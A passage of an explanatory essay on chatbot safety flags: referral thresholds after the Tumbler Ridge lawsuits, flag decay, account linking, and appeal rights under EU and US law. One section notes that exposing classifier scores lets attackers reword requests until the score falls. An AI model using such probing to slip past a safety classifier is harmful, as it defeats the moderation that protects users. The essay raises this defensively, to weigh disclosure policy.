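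A reviewer could be 95% sure that a conversation broke the rules on violence and still think there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user would attack anyone. The confidence stored with a flag is the first number, but a referral depends mainly on the second, so the record should hold the second separately.

How high that number has to be depends on the costs of both kinds of mistake. Suppose that preventing an attack is worth subjecting 1,000 harmless people to a police inquiry. If the police could always prevent an attack after a referral, the company should refer anyone whose probability of attacking exceeds

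1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the police could prevent only one attack in four, the threshold would rise to about 0.4%. At either level, the vast majority of referrals would concern people who would never have hurt anyone, and the inquiry could harm some of them. Nobody has good estimates for these quantities, and reviewers can't reliably tell 0.1% from 0.4%. Still, the calculation shows that a referral can be justified when an attack is very unlikely, and that one terrible outcome doesn't prove the threshold was wrong when the company chose it.

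The lawsuit's central allegation concerns a decision not to act. A database of flags and actions would record a ban, but it might omit a referral that managers considered and rejected, leaving evidence of it only in messages and memories. A company should also record rejected referrals, including the criteria, the estimated risk, the people who recommended the referral and the person who decided against it. Such a record might have made no difference in June, but it would have given staff a decision to revisit if new evidence arrived, and it would help a court determine what happened.

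### Linking accounts, and how long the flag should last

After a company bans a user, it can no longer monitor them unless it recognizes them when they return. Van Rootselaar reportedly had a second ChatGPT account, so the June flag could have helped later only if OpenAI had connected the two accounts. If a is the strength of the June flag and l is the strength of the evidence that both accounts belong to the same person, the flag adds a·l to the case against the second account. When nobody has linked the accounts, l is 0 and the flag adds nothing, even if it never expires.

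The flag's age starts to matter once the company has linked the two accounts. The attack came 225 to 254 days after the June flag, depending on the date in June. The table assumes that the flag started with a weight of 0.7, that a new flag of the same weight appeared on the second account just before the attack, and that a total of 1 triggers a review. The weights and threshold are the illustrative ones used earlier for offenders who wait between violations, not OpenAI's.

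| Rule for the June flag | Share of its weight left | Total with the new flag | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires after 90 days | 0% | 0.70 | No |
| Half-life of 90 days | 14–18% | 0.80–0.82 | No |
| Half-life of 720 days | 78–81% | 1.25–1.26 | Yes |

The case is therefore evidence against fast expiry for flags about serious violence. It doesn't justify keeping every flag at full weight for years, because most people who write violent things to a chatbot are probably venting or writing fiction. A company could also give a confirmed violence flag one effect that doesn't decay, such as sending any new flag on a linked account straight to a human reviewer.

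One drawback of linking accounts is that a company has to keep identifying details about people it has banned, such as payment cards, phone numbers or devices, to recognize them if they return. These details can also be wrong or shared. Someone who uses the same computer as a banned sibling could inherit a flag for planning violence, which is a far worse mistake than inheriting one for spam. The company should store its confidence in the link separately from its confidence in the flag, and let people contest the link without having to argue about what somebody else wrote.

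### The lawsuits so far

The province's suit joined many others. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that school staff and people who were students at the time were filing 30 suits in the Northern District of California, where victims' families had already filed seven. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

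The province wants damages to help pay for the town's recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI published the description of its review process in April, two months after the attack. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised.

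Such an order could lead OpenAI and its competitors to refer many more people to the police. Its effect would depend on what it required them to send. A referral that included the conversation, the reviewer's estimate of the risk and the reasons for it would let the police decide which people to visit first. If companies sent only an account name and the word "violence", the police would face the same problem NCMEC had with Amazon's reports, and could miss a serious warning among thousands of weak ones.

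## Rights to an explanation and an appeal

The families in Tumbler Ridge can sue OpenAI because their losses are enormous. Someone who loses a chatbot account by mistake rarely has enough at stake to hire a lawyer, and needs a cheaper way to find out what happened and object. European law offers several, though it is often unclear which cover AI services.

### What a person can contest

A person can object to the flag itself, to its being attributed to them, to the rule that turned flags into a decision, or to the penalty. Each objection requires different information and should lead to a different remedy.

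| Objection | What the person needs to see | What should change if they are right |
|---|---|---|
| "That message was fiction" | The message, the policy wording at the time, the stated reason | The company withdraws the flag, corrects any training label and counts the error against the detector release |
| "Someone else wrote it" | The evidence tying the message to the account, or one account to another | The company breaks the link and rechecks other links that rest on the same evidence |
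| "Your rule shouldn't cover this" | The version of the rule and the flags that satisfied it | The company changes the rule and reruns it for everyone it affected |
| "A permanent ban is too harsh" | The flags that counted, their ages and weights, the usual penalties | The flags stand, the penalty falls and the company reviews similar penalties |

A person who knows only one ground for a decision may contest the wrong thing. The example account's restriction has the polynomial c1·c2 + h·r, so the account's owner has to defeat c1 or c2, and also h or r. If the notice mentions only the classifier, the owner can win the appeal against c1 and stay restricted because of the hash match. If every flag reached the owner through one doubtful link l, the polynomial is l·(c1·c2 + h·r), and defeating the link is enough. A company that stores the polynomial can work out what the owner has to defeat and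 put it in the notice.

Researchers who study contestable AI (systems designed so that people can challenge their decisions) distinguish explanations from justifications. *Record Sufficiency* adopts a version of this distinction in which an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification gives reasons for accepting it. For example, a classifier score of 0.93 explains a flag but doesn't justify it. A justification would include the rule and what in the message broke it.

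The paper also shows how a good record can expose a bad decision. In one invented case, a system applies a rule about changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment has begun. The dates in the record show that the change came before enrolment, so the rule didn't apply. In another invented case, the record contains a false claim that the people who labelled an item were unanimous. That record passed every automated check, and a reader could detect this only by comparing it with logs that the decision-maker didn't write. An appeal reviewer therefore needs the detector's logs as well as the first reviewer's summary.

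US courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies later. An AI company could adopt the same rule. If a reviewer rejected the original ground but found another, the company would issue a new decision, which the user could also appeal.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, which stores content at users' request, to explain why it restricted someone's content or account. It must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which rule the content broke and why, and how to seek redress. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the company for free, and the company can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets users go to an independent dispute body. Platforms must engage with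 these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

Some of these rights cover fewer services than others. According to an outline of the Act by EMR (2022), a media-law institute, the duty to give reasons applies to all hosting services, but the rules on complaints and outside disputes apply only to online platforms and exempt small firms. Online platforms spread users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. Someone banned over a private chat may therefore have a right to reasons but no right under the Act to complain or go to a dispute body.

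Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type. They also see elements of a platform in custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users can offer to others. The law is unsettled, and scholars still disagree about whether even an ordinary search engine is a hosting service.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. They say it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The designation also doesn't settle whether someone banned over a private chat can use Articles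 20 and 21 of the DSA.

In the meantime, the companies decide for themselves which services their reports cover. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of ChatGPT, along with its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the first Sora video generator. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the official template doesn't always suit such a service.

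These reports are a poor guide to how often flags are wrong. The Act requires companies to give indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. OpenAI said under that heading in its report for 2024 that a new moderation model had scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, which doesn't show how many bans were mistaken. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service in its 2025 figures, so the total overstates how many people lost access.

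### Data-protection rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is often more useful than the Digital Services Act to someone flagged over a private chat, because it applies to personal data whether or not anyone published it. Under Article 15, a person can ask for a copy of their data, who received it, how long the company plans to keep it and, if it came from elsewhere, its source. The company normally has a month to reply. Article 16 lets the person have inaccurate data corrected. Unlike the Digital Services Act, Article 19 requires the company to tell everyone who received the data about any correction or deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

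Correction works best for facts the company can check, such as whether an account belonged to the user. A user who says that a flagged question wasn't dangerous is disputing a judgement, and the company may reply that it accurately recorded the classifier's output.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. A slower reply from a chatbot is probably not significant enough, but losing a tool that someone needs for work might be. A decision may still fall under Article 22 if a human signs off on it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A similar problem arises if a reviewer almost always follows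 the detector's score.

The court went further in February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency could show how different personal data would have changed the result. Setting a flag to 0 in a provenance polynomial gives this kind of explanation directly, because it shows whether the restriction would stand without that flag.

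These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed their negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a trade-union institute's finding that the Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and a banned user might similarly use one to find a flag.

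### Logging and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 86 entitles people seriously affected by a decision based on such a system to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties will help few chatbot users, because the list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in exams, but not deciding whom to ban from a chatbot.

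The logging duties haven't started because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

It is less clear when Article 86 will apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include logging. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

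### The US rules on credit reports

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the closest legal model for a full system of traceable, expiring flags. It governs agencies that collect people's payment histories and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. Most negative entries must drop off a report after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. For an unpaid debt, the seven years run from the original missed payments, so selling the debt to a collector doesn't restart the period.

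If someone disputes an entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the information. It must correct or delete anything that proves wrong or that it can't verify, so the person doesn't have to prove the entry wrong to have it removed. A supplier that confirms an error must also correct it with the other national agencies it reported to. The agency can restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that it is accurate, and must then tell the person within five business days.

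The seven-year limit doesn't apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more, or for jobs paying at least $75,000. The same entry can therefore expire for one purpose and still count for another. Similarly, a safety flag could stop counting towards a block after 90 days but still count when the user applies for access to a model with fewer biology safeguards.

The Act has no equivalent of confidence, because an entry is either on the report or not. It also generally doesn't cover a company's own records of its dealings with a customer, so it won't help a user banned by an AI developer. It might become relevant if developers began buying lists of banned users from an intermediary.

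### Whether stated reasons are specific enough

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, with personal data removed. The Act requires each statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this standard has no benchmark. They cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements are based on a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a breach of the law. The database leaves out the moderated content, so readers must rely mainly on the category label to understand what happened.

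The labels overlap. "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which other categories also largely cover. Every substantive breach is also a breach of the terms, so a company can truthfully choose the vaguer label.

*Record Sufficiency* examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and a stricter reading raised that to 24. One platform filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The best statement named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use, which its developer could easily check, fix or dispute. The sample is small, and a language model graded it with one person checking. The statements sent to users may also contain more detail than the public copies.

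Even the basic facts that platforms report about their moderation decisions can be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements about individual decisions from eight social networks with the networks' own summary reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked none of their individual statements as fully automated. Users need to know whether a decision was fully automated when deciding whether to invoke Article 22. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, excluding advertisements, but the database of individual statements held only 170,000.

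### How often challenges succeed

Users often win when they complain. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally in the Act's first two years. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (Maynard) calculates a higher rate from very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The other figures in the table come from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that covers six social networks.

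| Decisions | Number | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints, July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside disputes reported by platforms, same period | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions, April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, account suspensions where it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

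The fall from 88% to 59% shows how much depends on the record. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. The problem was worst for account suspensions. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible cases and asked for the last item that had broken the rules in each, but platforms seldom provided it and sometimes said they couldn't find it. A platform that had stored a link from each suspension to the flags that led to it could have answered with one query.

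*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also reports that some platforms struggle to trace a decision from start to finish. Some of its authors work for User Rights, another dispute body, and the rest work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the subject. When User Rights could review the substance of a platform's decision, it found against the platform in 72% of cases. TikTok ultimately handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%.

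The dispute bodies are least useful to people who say that someone else used their account. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts, and a Hungarian body rejected complaints about suspensions that followed hacking because it found no separate decision to challenge. The centre also excludes cases about child sexual abuse material, where a false accusation can do the most damage.

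Reversal rates cover only the decisions people choose to contest, so they aren't error rates. Internal reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Anthropic's worldwide rate was about 11% in early 2026, while 46% of contested TikTok removals were overturned, but this difference doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate than TikTok's removals.

Published precision figures let outsiders check a company's claims about its moderation. TikTok reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its actions were wrong. It also reported about 259 million actions on its own initiative and reversed about 7.1 million, or 2.8%. That is higher than the implied error rate, but the figures cover somewhat different decisions, so they don't prove that the precision is overstated. Outsiders can't make this comparison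 for an AI developer that doesn't publish its precision.

### When reasons could help evaders

A detailed reason can help an attacker as well as an honest user. If a notice gives the classifier's score, an attacker can reword the request and check whether the score falls. With only a verdict, the attacker has to keep guessing, and each failed guess may add a flag. Companies therefore have good reason to hide scores and thresholds. They have less reason to hide which message they flagged and under which rule, because attackers usually know what they were attempting, while innocent users often don't know what triggered the flag. Secrecy is also harder to defend when precision is low. At 8% precision, about eleven innocent people are left uninformed for every violator hindered.

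One answer is graded disclosure. The user would see the message, the rule, whether a person had checked it, and when the restriction ends. An independent reviewer would also see the scores, thresholds and detector version. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the phone contract case, ruling that a company that claims its information is a trade secret must hand it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

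Withholding evidence harms users, who can't rebut what they haven't seen. If the company doesn't tell a user which device links two accounts, the reviewer may never learn that the device belongs to the user's brother. Independent review is also slow, taking 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe, and it exposes private conversations to another organisation. It fails if the company doesn't send the record.

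Companies can also penalize people who use appeals to probe the system. OpenAI warns that misusing its complaints process may lead to action, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube in six months for manifestly unfounded complaints. Such penalties make probing riskier, but they may also deter honest users who can't judge the strength of their case without seeing the evidence.

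### When privacy law favours deletion

An auditor wants a company to keep the flagged content, but the GDPR requires it to keep personal data no longer than necessary. The company can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, and people can ask it to hold data that they need for a claim of their own. To do so, they have to learn of the flag before the company deletes the content, which it may do long before a six-month complaint period ends.

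The company could delete the content and keep the decision, the detector and policy versions, and a hash of the content. An auditor could still find every decision that relied on a faulty version. A user who had saved the conversation could submit it, and the company could check that its hash matched. But if nobody had saved the conversation, reviewers could not judge whether the flag was right, and the company could not run a newer detector on it.

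Hashes are also less private than they look. Anyone who suspects what a short message said can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but not the company. A hash tied to an account is still personal data under current law, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

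The company could protect most users' privacy by keeping an encrypted copy of the flagged content only when the flag led to a penalty, and only until the appeal period ends. But engineers who discovered a fault a year later would have no content to recheck. Reviewing a random sample before deletion would let the company estimate the error rate, though it wouldn't help anyone outside the sample. The company should probably keep content from police referrals longer, because an investigation can outlast the appeal period.
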